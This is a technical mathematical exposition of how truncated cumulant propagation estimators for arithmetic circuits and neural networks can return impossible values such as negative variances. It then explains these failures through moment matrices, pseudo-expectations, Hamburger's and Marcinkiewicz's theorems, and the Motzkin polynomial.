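# Invalid outputs from truncated cumulant estimators: negative variances, impossible covariance matrices and probabilities outside zero and one

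## How a truncated cumulant estimator works

Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of a circuit or neural network over random inputs. The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws many inputs, computes the output for each and takes the mean. Cumulant propagation instead works from the description of the circuit, without running any inputs through it. It starts with a few cumulants of the inputs (means, covariances and their higher-order counterparts), calculates the same statistics for each intermediate value in turn, and returns the mean of the final value. Even a modest circuit has far too many cumulants to track, so a practical estimator truncates, meaning that it tracks some cumulants and sets the rest to zero.

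Truncation can produce invalid outputs, meaning estimates that no probability distribution of the required kind could have, such as a negative variance, a covariance matrix that no set of variables could have, or a probability of 1.2. The truncated cumulant estimator comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described it for arithmetic circuits in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, where they also reported that it often gives negative estimates for squares. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed a version for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

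### Moments and cumulants

A moment is the expectation of a product of random variables, such as $E[X]$, $E[XY]$ or $E[X^2Y]$. Moments mix several kinds of information together. If $X$ and $Y$ both have mean 10 and small variances, $E[XY]$ comes out near 100 whether or not the two have anything to do with each other. Cumulants pull these contributions apart. The joint cumulant $\kappa(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ measures the part of the joint behaviour of $n$ variables that smaller groups of them do not account for, and the partition formula defines it:

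$$E[X_1X_2\cdots X_n]=\sum_{\pi}\ \prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa(X_i : i\in S).$$

The sum runs over every partition $\pi$ of the $n$ variables, that is, every way of dividing them into non-overlapping blocks with none left out. One variable has one partition, so $\kappa(X)=E[X]$. Two variables have two, which gives $E[XY]=\kappa(X,Y)+E[X]E[Y]$, so $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance. Three variables have five:

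$$E[XYZ]=\kappa(X,Y,Z)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)E[Z]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)E[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)E[X]+E[X]E[Y]E[Z].$$

Each order introduces one new unknown, so one can solve for the cumulants order by order. Variables may repeat. For example, $\kappa(X,X)$ is the variance of $X$, and $\kappa_n(X)$ denotes the cumulant of $n$ copies of $X$. Four copies have fifteen partitions. If $X$ has mean zero, the eleven partitions that contain a block of size one contribute nothing, leaving $E[X^4]=\kappa_4(X)+3\kappa_2(X)^2$.

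Cumulants are multilinear, meaning linear in each argument separately: $\kappa(aX+bY,Z)=a\,\kappa(X,Z)+b\,\kappa(Y,Z)$, and likewise at higher orders. The joint cumulant of $X_1,\dots,X_n$ is the coefficient of $t_1t_2\cdots t_n$ in the power series of $\log E[\exp(t_1X_1+\dots+t_nX_n)]$, assuming that this expectation exists for $t_1,\dots,t_n$ near zero. If the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, the expectation factors into one piece per group, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which no term contains a $t$ from both groups. The joint cumulant is therefore zero. A constant is independent of everything, so all its cumulants after the first are zero.

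For jointly Gaussian variables with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same logarithm is $\mu^{\top}t+\tfrac12t^{\top}\Sigma t$. This is a polynomial of degree two, so a Gaussian's cumulants above order two are all zero. For a standard Gaussian $z$, with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth moment is therefore $0+3\cdot1^2=3$.

### Circuits at orders one and two

An arithmetic circuit is a list of nodes $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Each node is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes (possibly the same node twice). The inputs $z_1,z_2,\dots$ are independent standard Gaussians, and the goal is to estimate the expected value of the last node. Each node depends only on earlier ones, so an estimator can compute statistics in one pass through the list. The truncation order $K$ is the highest cumulant order it tracks.

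With $K=1$, the estimator tracks only means, which Christiano and colleagues call mean propagation. An input has mean $\mu=0$ and a constant $c$ has $\mu=c$. If $x_k=x_a+x_b$, then $\mu_k=\mu_a+\mu_b$, which is exact if the two earlier means are. If $x_k=x_ax_b$, then $\mu_k=\mu_a\mu_b$, which is right only when the factors have zero covariance. The product rule fails even for $z\cdot z$, where it returns $0\cdot0=0$ although the true mean of $z^2$ is 1.

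Covariance propagation, with $K=2$, also keeps a covariance $\sigma_{jk}$ for every pair of nodes and a variance $\sigma_{kk}$ for every node. An input has variance 1 and covariance 0 with everything before it. For a sum gate, multilinearity gives $\sigma_{jk}=\sigma_{ja}+\sigma_{jb}$ and $\sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{aa}+2\sigma_{ab}+\sigma_{bb}$. For a product gate the rules are

$$\mu_k=\mu_a\mu_b+\sigma_{ab},$$
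$$\sigma_{jk}=\sigma_{ja}\mu_b+\sigma_{jb}\mu_a\qquad(j<k),$$
$$\sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb}+\sigma_{ab}^2+\sigma_{aa}\mu_b^2+\sigma_{bb}\mu_a^2+2\sigma_{ab}\mu_a\mu_b.$$

The rule for the mean is exact, because it is the partition formula for two variables. Expanding $E[x_jx_ax_b]-E[x_j]E[x_ax_b]$ by the three-variable formula gives the two terms shown plus the third-order cumulant $\kappa(x_j,x_a,x_b)$, which the covariance rule omits. Christiano and colleagues justify the omission by treating the nodes as jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian is the maximum entropy distribution, roughly the least structured one, for a given covariance matrix, and if the nodes depart from it, there is no obvious reason to expect an error in one direction rather than the other.

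For $z^2$, these rules now give a mean of $0\cdot0+1=1$ and a variance of $1\cdot1+1^2=2$, since every variance term containing a mean vanishes. Both are correct, because $E[z^2]=1$ and $E[z^4]-1=2$. In the circuit $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, the covariance has to be carried through more gates. Mean propagation gives $0\cdot1=0$, but the true mean is 1. At order two, the variance of $z_2$ enters the covariance of $1+z_2$ with $z_2$, and then the covariance of $1+z_2$ with $z_1+z_2$. That last covariance is 1, and the product gate adds it to the mean, which gives the correct answer.

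Squaring again makes the order-two variance estimate wrong. For $z^4=(z^2)^2$, the estimated mean is $1\cdot1+2=3$, which is still exact, but the estimated variance is $2\cdot2+2^2+2+2+4=16$, while the true variance is 96. The estimate omits the third and fourth cumulants of $z^2$, which are 8 and 48 and contribute $4\cdot8+48=80$ to the true variance. One more squaring makes the mean wrong too, because the estimate of $E[z^8]$ uses the variance of 16 and gives $9+16=25$ instead of 105.

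### The general rule, and gates that occur twice

At a general order $K$, the estimator must give each new node a value for every cumulant up to order $K$ that contains it alongside earlier nodes. The properties above are enough for inputs, constants and sums. Products need an identity, published by Leonov and Shiryaev in 1959, that expresses cumulants of products in terms of cumulants of the individual factors. The identity is a sum over those partitions of the list of all factors that connect the products. Each of these partitions contributes the product of the cumulants of its blocks. As Guerder (2026) states the condition in *Cycle structure of random standardized permutations*, a partition connects the products if any factor can be reached from any other by steps that each stay inside a block of the partition or inside one of the products. *Long time justification of wave turbulence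 theory* (2023) gives a short proof of the same formula, which expands the expectation of the whole product in terms of the individual factors and splits each partition uniquely into pieces that cannot be split further.

When a cumulant of order $r$ contains a single product $x_ax_b$ and other nodes $Y_2,\dots,Y_r$, the identity reduces to

$$\kappa(x_ax_b,Y_2,\dots,Y_r)=\kappa(x_a,x_b,Y_2,\dots,Y_r)+\sum_{S}\kappa(x_a,Y_S)\,\kappa(x_b,Y_{S^c}),$$

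where $S$ ranges over all subsets of the $Y$s, including the empty one, and $S^c$ is the rest. The leading term has order $r+1$. At $r=K$ it lies beyond the truncation order, and this is where the zero-cumulant default comes in: any cumulant that the estimator does not track counts as zero. The product rule of mean propagation is this default applied to a covariance. The Gaussian assumption of covariance propagation is the same default applied to orders three and four.

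When a gate appears more than once in a cumulant, as it does in every variance, there is more than one way to expand it. For example, in $\kappa(x,x)$ with $x=z\cdot z$, one can expand both copies of $x$ together, which gives four factors, or expand one copy and leave the other as it is. The two methods give the same result if every term is kept, but they can differ after truncation.

Expanding both copies at order two leaves the partitions of four $z$s into pairs that link the two products. There are two of them, each worth 1, so the variance is 2. The pseudocode in Christiano and colleagues, their Algorithm 1, expands only one copy. (It also prints $x_a$ in a place where $x_b$ must be meant, which makes no difference here because both factors are $z$.) Read literally, it computes

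$$\kappa(x,x)=\kappa(z,z,x)+2\,\kappa(z)\,\kappa(z,x).$$

The term $\kappa(z,z,x)$ has order three, so an estimator with $K=2$ replaces it with zero. The other term is zero because $z$ has mean zero. The algorithm therefore returns a variance of 0 for $z^2$, although the covariance rules earlier in the same appendix give 2. The whole variance comes from the dropped term, since $\kappa(z,z,z^2)=2$.

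From here on, we follow the covariance rules. When a gate occurs several times in one cumulant, we expand every copy before dropping any untracked terms. The identity permits this because different positions in the list of factors may carry the same random variable, as *Subspace embeddings with the rerandomized SRHT* (2026) points out. Wu and colleagues also expand every copy in their formula for cumulants of powers.

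The convention does not help when two separate gates compute the same function. Let $x_3=z_1z_2$ and $x_4=z_1z_2$ be distinct nodes. At order two, the estimator correctly gives each a variance of 1, but the covariance rule gives $\sigma_{34}=0$ when the true value is 1. The error comes from dropping the third-order cumulant $\kappa(x_3,z_1,z_2)=1$, and an estimator that tracked it would get the covariance right.

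### Dense and sparse tracking

An estimator that uses dense tracking keeps every cumulant up to order $K$, so the computation it needs rises steeply with $K$. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has 1,000 means, 500,500 distinct variances and covariances, and about 167 million distinct third-order cumulants. Covariance propagation on a circuit of $n$ gates takes time proportional to $n^2$.

Sparse tracking computes only a chosen subset of the cumulants. In the order-two version of Christiano and colleagues, the estimator is given a list of pairs of nodes. It computes covariances only for those pairs and substitutes zero wherever an update rule uses any other covariance. The running time is proportional to the size of the circuit plus the length of the list, and the result approaches that of covariance propagation as the list grows to include all pairs. At higher orders, the list contains longer tuples.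 Summing naively over all partitions takes time exponential in the length of a tuple, but some bookkeeping reduces the total to roughly the square of the number of listed tuples. For cumulants of very high order, a well-chosen list can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

The estimate depends on which pairs are listed. For $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, the estimator gets the correct answer through a chain of covariances. If the list omits the pair $(1+z_2,\,z_2)$, the chain breaks and the estimate falls back to 0, even if the list includes the two factors of the final product. The zero assigned to an unlisted pair also differs from a zero the estimator has worked out, such as the true zero covariance of two independent inputs. It replaces a covariance that may be large and that the estimator could often have computed with little extra work.

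### Neural networks

Wu and colleagues treat multilayer perceptrons, networks that alternate between multiplying a vector of $n$ values by a weight matrix $W$ and applying a fixed function $\varphi$, the activation function, to each entry. The matrix step is easy because it is linear. If $Z=WX$, the mean of $Z$ is $W\mu$ and its covariance matrix is $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. In general

$$\kappa(Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_r})=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_r}W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\;\kappa(X_{j_1},\dots,X_{j_r}).$$

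This step is exact, and multiplying in one index at a time takes on the order of $n^{r+1}$ operations. At width 256, the leading term in the basic algorithm's operation count for the common activation function ReLU, $\max(z,0)$, is about 117 million per hidden layer at $K=2$ and about 10 billion at $K=3$. From $K=3$ upwards, storing the largest table of cumulants in factorised form reduces the operation count by a factor of about $n$, but the count then grows with the square of the depth.

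The activation step is harder, since most activation functions are not polynomials and the identity for products does not apply directly. The remedy is to expand $\varphi$ in Hermite polynomials, $1,\ x,\ x^2-1$ and so on, which are orthogonal to one another under a standard Gaussian. For a neuron with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be a Gaussian with the same two numbers. The $k$-th Hermite coefficient is

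$$\hat\varphi_k=\frac{1}{\sigma^k}\,E\!\left[\varphi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The coefficient $\hat\varphi_0$ is the average of $\varphi(Y)$, and $\hat\varphi_1$ is its average slope. If the inputs $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ to two neurons are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of the outputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\varphi(Z_i),\varphi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\varphi_k^{(i)}\,\hat\varphi_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)^k,$$

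where the superscripts mark which neuron's mean and variance go into each coefficient. At order two the algorithm keeps only the $k=1$ term for two different neurons. In a wide random network such covariances are typically of size $1/\sqrt n$, so the higher powers soon become negligible. When $i=j$ the covariance is a variance, which does not shrink with width, and cutting the series short does lasting damage. With $\varphi(z)=z^2$ and a standard Gaussian input, $\hat\varphi_1=0$ and $\hat\varphi_2=2$. The $k=1$ term alone would give a variance of 0 again, just as the literal reading of Algorithm 1 does, and the correct 2 comes entirely from $k=2$.

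Wu and colleagues avoid this by handling repeated neurons through powers of the activation function. They compute $E[\varphi(Y)^2]-E[\varphi(Y)]^2$ directly, which gives $3-1=2$ for the square. For ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, it gives about 0.341, whereas the first term of the series would give 0.25. At higher orders, the algorithm again combines the tracked cumulants in a sum over connected partitions, weighted by Hermite coefficients, and truncates that sum after finitely many terms. When $K$ is odd, it also tracks the total of certain cumulants of order $K+1$, so their version of mean propagation tracks an average variance as well as the means. On wide random networks, the method can be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

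### Six properties of a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues wanted to formalise the way mathematicians informally make a best guess at a quantity and revise it as relevant considerations turn up. They did not set out to build a fast numerical method. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity $X$ and any set of arguments about it, and returns a single number as the best guess. In cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of cumulants to track. They name six properties that a heuristic estimator should have.

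Three of them are routine. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of $X$ should not change when an argument irrelevant to $X$ is added or when the arguments are repeated or reordered. The other three matter more for invalid outputs.

An estimator is linear if its estimate of $aX+bY$ equals $a$ times its estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times its estimate of $Y$, given the same arguments. True expectations are linear, and so is cumulant propagation, because of its rule for sums. A linear estimator's values for $E[X^2]$, $E[XY]$ and $E[Y^2]$ determine its value for $E[(X-Y)^2]$.

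Under the presumption of independence, we estimate $E[XY]$ by the product of the separate estimates of $E[X]$ and $E[Y]$ unless an argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related. Number theorists guess at the number of twin primes this way. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent suggests about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. Accounting for known correlations, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raises this by about 30%. The same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ gives the same count, which is far too high because one of the two is always even. The presumption is therefore a starting point that later arguments may overturn. The zero-cumulant default extends it to larger groups by presuming that $n$ variables have no $n$-way interaction until someone points one out. Christiano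 and colleagues consider this default better than nothing but doubt that it is the right guess.

Respect for proofs requires that, for every proof that $X\ge0$, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at or above zero, whatever other arguments accompany it. Together with linearity, this also means that provably equal quantities must get equal estimates. The strength of respect for proofs depends on the proof system. Christiano and colleagues single out sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

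By design, the list omits any requirement that each new argument improve the estimate. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A=1$ moves the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so a valid argument has doubled the error. Tracking one more cumulant can also increase the error in this way.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" reports that cumulant propagation has five of the six properties but lacks respect for proofs, and that its authors know of no estimator with all six. The proof that $X^2$ is never negative takes one line, yet the method often returns a negative estimate for $E[X^2]$. Its update rules add and multiply cumulants without checking that the tracked values, with all untracked cumulants set to zero, belong to any distribution.

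## What estimates must satisfy to describe a real distribution

A list of moments or cumulants is realizable if at least one probability distribution has all of them. A complete list up to some order can contain either moments or cumulants, because the partition formula converts one into the other. Checking every distribution is impossible, so a practical test has to start from conditions that all distributions satisfy. The moment problem, which Stieltjes posed in 1894, is the question of whether those conditions are also sufficient.

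### Squares and the moment matrix

Take a single variable $X$ with moments $m_k=E[X^k]$, so that $m_0=1$. For any polynomial $p(x)=c_0+c_1x+\dots+c_dx^d$, the value $p(X)^2$ is never negative, so its average cannot be negative either. Expanding the square gives

$$E[p(X)^2]=\sum_{i,j=0}^{d}c_ic_j\,m_{i+j}=c^{\top}H_d\,c,$$

where $H_d$ is the moment matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $m_{i+j}$ (counting from zero). A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when $c^{\top}H_dc\ge0$ for every vector $c$. Requiring a non-negative average for every squared polynomial up to degree $2d$ is therefore the same as requiring $H_d$ to be positive semidefinite.

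In the smallest interesting case, $d=1$, the determinant of $H_1$ is $m_2-m_1^2$, as *Moment problems and bounds for matrix-valued smeared spectral functions* (2025) points out, so the test reduces to the rule that a variance cannot be negative. With several variables, the matrix's rows and columns correspond to monomials such as $1, X, Y, X^2, XY$, and each entry is the average of the product of its row and column monomials. If the monomials stop at degree one, the test is equivalent to requiring the covariance matrix to be positive semidefinite.

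### A lower limit on the fourth cumulant

The next case up already restricts higher cumulants. Let $X$ have mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant $s$. Then $m_3=s$ and $m_4=\kappa_4+3$, and the moment matrix on $1, X, X^2$ is

$$H_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&s\\1&s&\kappa_4+3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det H_2=2+\kappa_4-s^2.$$

The top left two-by-two block is the identity, so $H_2$ is positive semidefinite exactly when its determinant is at least zero. This gives the bound

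$$\kappa_4\ \ge\ s^2-2.$$

For a variable $X$ with mean 0, variance 1 and skewness $s$, the bound $\kappa_4\ge s^2-2$ holds because the average of $(X^2-sX-1)^2$ is $\kappa_4+2-s^2$, which cannot be negative. The average is zero only if $X$ always equals one of the two roots of $x^2-sx-1$, so only distributions with two possible values reach the bound. When $s=0$ the roots are $\pm1$, and a fair coin with those values has $\kappa_4=-2$, the lowest value for any variable of variance 1. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes $\kappa_4$ for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 as $\mathrm{Var}(X^2)-2$, which is at least $-2$ because a variance cannot be negative. For a general variance the bound becomes $\kappa_4\ge\kappa_3^2/\kappa_2-2\kappa_2^2$. For example, the square of a standard Gaussian has $\kappa_2=2$ and $\kappa_3=8$, so its $\kappa_4$ must be at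 least 24, and the actual value is 48.

$\kappa_4$ has no corresponding upper limit. Moving a tiny amount of the two-valued distribution's probability very far out can raise the fourth moment by any amount while barely changing the lower ones. Small corrections then restore the lower moments, so every pair $(s,\kappa_4)$ on or above the curve belongs to some distribution. A default of $\kappa_4=0$ is therefore compatible with the first three cumulants if $|s|\le\sqrt2$ and incompatible otherwise.

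### Linear estimates, pseudo-expectations and moments

The weakest consistency requirement for estimates is linearity. Any choice of numbers for the monomials extends to all polynomials by adding up terms, and cumulant propagation always produces estimates of this sort. Linearity alone permits a mean of 0 with a second moment of $-1$. Schmüdgen (2020), in *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem*, notes that every linear assignment is the average under some signed measure, roughly a distribution in which some probabilities may be negative. In this example, a weight of 2 on the value 0 and $-\tfrac12$ on each of $\pm1$ gives the required mean and second moment, and the weights sum to 1.

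A pseudo-expectation up to degree $2d$ linearly assigns a number to each polynomial of degree up to $2d$, giving 1 to the constant 1 and at least zero to the square of every polynomial of degree up to $d$. The condition on squares means that its moment matrix is positive semidefinite. Schmüdgen, like most of the mathematical literature, calls these positive linear functionals. Much of ordinary probability still holds, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so correlations stay between $-1$ and $1$. If an estimator's values always formed a pseudo-expectation, they would satisfy every inequality with a sum-of-squares proof within that degree. Semidefinite programming can search for such values efficiently.

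Realizability is the strongest of these requirements. The moments of a distribution always form a pseudo-expectation, but some pseudo-expectations are not the moments of any distribution.

For one real variable, with moments of every degree specified, a linear assignment of values to polynomials comes from a distribution exactly when every square receives a non-negative value. This is Hamburger's theorem, from 1920. It follows from Haviland's theorem, which requires non-negative values for all polynomials that are nowhere negative, because in one variable every such polynomial is a sum of squares. Its real roots have even multiplicity, since the polynomial would otherwise change sign, and its other roots come in conjugate pairs that contribute factors of the form $(x-u)^2+v^2$. A product of squares and sums of two squares is itself a sum of squares.

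For a finite list of moments, a positive semidefinite moment matrix does not quite guarantee that a matching distribution exists. If $m_1=m_2=m_3=0$ and $m_4=1$, the matrix $H_2$ has 1, 0, 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is positive semidefinite. But a variable with mean 0 and variance 0 is always 0 and cannot have a fourth moment of 1. Real distributions can come arbitrarily close to these moments. If total probability $\varepsilon$ is split equally between the points $\pm\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ and the rest is at 0, the fourth moment is 1 and the variance $\sqrt\varepsilon$ tends to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. Schmüdgen describes such cases as having atoms at infinity, and proves that in one variable they are the only exceptions. If $H_d$ is positive semidefinite, some distribution matches every moment below the top one, and its top moment is at most the listed value. Trying to enlarge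 the matrix can expose the exceptions. In this example, the rows and columns for $X$ and $X^3$ form a block with entries $0, 1, 1, m_6$, whose determinant is $-1$ whatever $m_6$ is, so the larger matrix cannot be positive semidefinite.

### Several variables and the Motzkin polynomial

With two variables the gap is much wider, since a polynomial can be non-negative everywhere without being a sum of squares. Hilbert knew this in 1888. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial,

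$$M(x,y)=x^4y^2+x^2y^4-3x^2y^2+1.$$

$M$ is never negative, because the arithmetic mean of $x^4y^2$, $x^2y^4$ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, $x^2y^2$. Suppose $M$ were a sum of squares of polynomials, $\sum f_i^2$. As $M$ has no $x^6$ term, no $f_i$ can contain $x^3$. The absence of $x^4$ then rules out $x^2$, and the absence of $x^2$ rules out $x$. The same goes for powers of $y$. Each $f_i$ can therefore contain only the monomials $1$, $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, and the only product of two of these that gives $x^2y^2$ is $xy\cdot xy$. The coefficient of $x^2y^2$ in $\sum f_i^2$ is then a sum of squares of real numbers, so it cannot equal $-3$, the coefficient in $M$.

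Schmüdgen deduces, by separating convex sets, that some pseudo-expectation gives $M$ a negative value. It is not hard to write one down up to degree six. Let $\tilde E$ give the value 0 to every monomial with an odd exponent, and otherwise

$$\tilde E[x^2]=\tilde E[y^2]=3,\quad \tilde E[x^4]=\tilde E[y^4]=18,\quad \tilde E[x^6]=\tilde E[y^6]=300,$$
$$\tilde E[x^2y^2]=1,\quad \tilde E[x^4y^2]=\tilde E[x^2y^4]=\tfrac12.$$

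The moment matrix on the ten monomials up to degree three splits into four blocks. One is the single entry 1 for $xy$. The others belong to $\{1,x^2,y^2\}$, to $\{x,x^3,xy^2\}$, and to the same three monomials as the second with $x$ and $y$ exchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&3\\3&18&1\\3&1&18\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&18&1\\18&300&\tfrac12\\1&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading minors are 1, 9 and 17 for the first block and 3, 576 and 5.25 for the second, so both blocks are positive definite and every square gets a non-negative value. But $\tilde E[M]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12-3+1=-1$, so no distribution can have these moments. Specifying more moments would not help, because one can extend the assignment to degree eight, ten and so on, and keep every matrix positive definite by making each new set of even moments large enough.

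Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote that non-negative averages for sums of squares are sufficient for a set of moments to be realizable. As a general statement about several variables this is false, but it is correct in several important cases:

- There is one real variable, and the list covers all degrees.
- There are any number of real variables, but the list contains only means and covariances. A Gaussian distribution exists for every positive semidefinite covariance matrix.
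- There are several real variables, the list covers all degrees, and the moments do not grow too fast. By a theorem of Nussbaum, it is enough that $\sum_n \tilde E[X_j^{2n}]^{-1/(2n)}$ diverges for each variable $X_j$. The extensions of the Motzkin example must violate this condition.
- The variables stay within a bounded region given by polynomial inequalities $f_i\ge0$, the list covers all degrees, and the estimates are non-negative for squares multiplied by any product of the $f_i$ as well as for plain squares.

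An estimator that never gives a square a negative average could still return $-1$ for the average of a polynomial that is never negative. This distinction between squares and other nonnegative polynomials does not arise for the order-two estimator with dense tracking, at least if the variables can take any real value.

### Which values the variables may take

Whether a list is realizable depends on which values the variables can take. If $X$ lies between 0 and 1, then $X(1-X)$ is never negative, so $m_2\le m_1$. If $X$ is a whole number, then $X(X-1)$ is never negative, so $m_2\ge m_1$. For a variable with mean $\tfrac12$, the possible variances are as follows.

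| Permitted values of $X$ | Possible variances |
|---|---|
| All real numbers | Any value from 0 up |
| Whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … | Any value from 1/4 up |
| The interval from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/4 |
| Only 0 and 1 | Exactly 1/4 |

Schmüdgen shows that a list of moments up to degree $2d$ comes from a distribution on an interval $[a,b]$ exactly when the expectations computed from it are non-negative for all polynomials of the form $p^2$ or $(b-x)(x-a)q^2$ with degree up to $2d$. These conditions are sufficient here because probability cannot escape to infinity on a bounded interval. *The Truncated Moment Problem on $\mathbb{N}_0$* (2015) treats the corresponding question for distributions on the whole numbers.

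A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 satisfies $X^k=X$, so all its moments equal its mean $p$, and all its cumulants are functions of $p$. For example, at $p=\tfrac12$, $\kappa_4$ must be $-\tfrac18$.

Estimates of joint statistics can be impossible even when the covariance matrix is positive semidefinite. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each equal 0 or 1, with estimated means 0.1 and 0.9 and estimated covariance 0.05. Both variances are 0.09, so the covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, and a pair of Gaussian variables could have exactly these means and covariances. But $A$ and $B$ could not, because they would both equal 1 with probability $0.09+0.05=0.14$, which is more than the 0.1 probability that $A$ equals 1.

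Checking every pair of variables is not enough either. Take three fair coins with values $s_1,s_2,s_3=\pm1$ and a correlation of $-0.4$ between each two. Any two such coins can exist, and the covariance matrix is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue 0.2. But at least two of three coins always agree, so $s_1s_2+s_1s_3+s_2s_3$ is either 3 or $-1$, and its average cannot be $-1.2$. The square of $s_1+s_2+s_3$ does not detect the problem, because its estimated average is $3-2.4=0.6$, which is positive. A square of higher degree detects it. Let $q=1+s_1s_2+s_1s_3+s_2s_3$, which is always 0 or 4. Then $q=(q/2)^2$, so a pseudo-expectation up to degree four that also respects $s_i^2=1$ cannot give $q$ the value $-0.2$ that these correlations imply. The same method works for any variables with finitely many possible values. A function that is never negative on those values has a real square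 root, which can be written as a polynomial because the set is finite. Checking squares is therefore sufficient for such variables if the degree is high enough, which for $n$ coins may mean degree $2n$.

### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

Taken literally, the zero-cumulant default specifies every cumulant, using the tracked values up to order $K$ and zero for all higher orders. A constant has this pattern with $K=1$ and a Gaussian has it with $K=2$. Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that no other distribution has it, so no distribution has a highest non-zero cumulant of order above two.

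Forré states the theorem in its classical form: if the logarithm of the characteristic function $E[e^{itX}]$ is a polynomial near $t=0$, its degree is at most two. The statement about cumulants needs a further argument, because a function whose Taylor coefficients are zero beyond some order need not be a polynomial. Forré gives this argument by counting partitions. If all cumulants above order $n$ are zero, only partitions into blocks of size at most $n$ contribute to a moment, and there are few enough of them that $E[e^{a|X|}]$ is finite for every $a$. The logarithm therefore equals its Taylor series near $t=0$, so it is a polynomial there.

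The theorem itself comes from a conflict between two rates of growth. Suppose that $E[e^{zX}]=e^{K(z)}$ for all complex $z$, where $K$ is a polynomial of degree $n\ge3$ with leading coefficient $c=\kappa_n/n!$. Since $|e^{(u+iv)X}|=e^{uX}$, the average satisfies $|E[e^{(u+iv)X}]|\le E[e^{uX}]$, an inequality known as the ridge property. In terms of $K$,

$$\mathrm{Re}\,K(u+iv)\le K(u)\quad\text{for all real }u,v.$$

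Let $z=re^{i\theta}$ with $r$ large, so the leading term dominates. The left side is about $c\,r^n\cos n\theta$ and the right side about $c\,r^n\cos^n\theta$. If $c>0$ and $n\ge3$, the inequality fails at $\theta=2\pi/n$, because the left side is about $c\,r^n$ and $\cos^n(2\pi/n)$ is less than 1. If $c<0$ and $n$ is even, $\theta=\pi/n$ gives a positive left side and a right side that is zero or negative to leading order. If $c<0$ and $n$ is odd, replacing $X$ by $-X$ makes the coefficient positive. For $n=2$ and $c>0$, the leading terms satisfy the inequality because $\cos2\theta\le\cos^2\theta$ for every angle.

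The result extends to several variables because joint cumulants are multilinear. If all joint cumulants above some order vanish, including those with repeated variables, then all cumulants of any weighted sum of the variables also vanish above that order. Every weighted sum must therefore be Gaussian, so the variables are jointly Gaussian.

An estimator that tracks a non-zero third or higher cumulant and treats all the untracked ones as zero therefore describes no distribution. The tracked values may still be possible. For example, a gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale $\tfrac12$, shifted to have mean zero, has first three cumulants $0, 1, 1$ and a fourth cumulant of 1.5. A variable with two possible values, about 1.62 and $-0.62$, has the same first three cumulants but a fourth of $-1$. Su and Wang (2026), in *Unit-Circle Moment Closure*, describe a closure as choosing one continuation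 from the many distributions that share the known low-order moments. With $K\ge3$, the zero-cumulant default usually picks a continuation that matches none of these distributions.

How soon this matters depends on how many of the zeros a calculation uses. With mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant $s$, setting $\kappa_4=0$ is harmless up to $|s|=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Setting $\kappa_5$ and $\kappa_6$ to zero as well brings in the moment matrix on $1,X,X^2,X^3$, whose determinant is

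$$12-24s^2-9s^4,$$

and this is negative once $|s|$ exceeds about 0.66. Each larger matrix can only narrow the range further. By Hamburger's theorem, any $s$ that survived every matrix would belong to a distribution, and by Marcinkiewicz's theorem the only such $s$ is 0. A small third cumulant thus leaves the low-degree estimates consistent with some distribution, while estimates of sufficiently high degree must eventually give some square a negative value.

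Individual cumulants above order two can be zero. Forré's example is a variable that is 0 with probability $\tfrac23$ and $\pm a$ with probability $\tfrac16$ each. With $a=\sqrt3$, its first five cumulants are those of a standard Gaussian, but the sixth is $-6$ instead of 0. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) examines how many consecutive zeros can follow a non-zero cumulant, which Marcinkiewicz's theorem does not settle.

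The theorem is also a poor guide to which truncation order will work best. In *Adjoint chaos via cumulant truncation*, Craske (2019) used truncated cumulant equations to estimate how an average in the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, responds to changes in the model's parameters. Truncating at order three gave a reasonable approximation, but truncating at order four gave a poor one. Craske finds the failure at order four unsurprising given the theorem, but the theorem applies equally to order three, so it cannot explain the difference.

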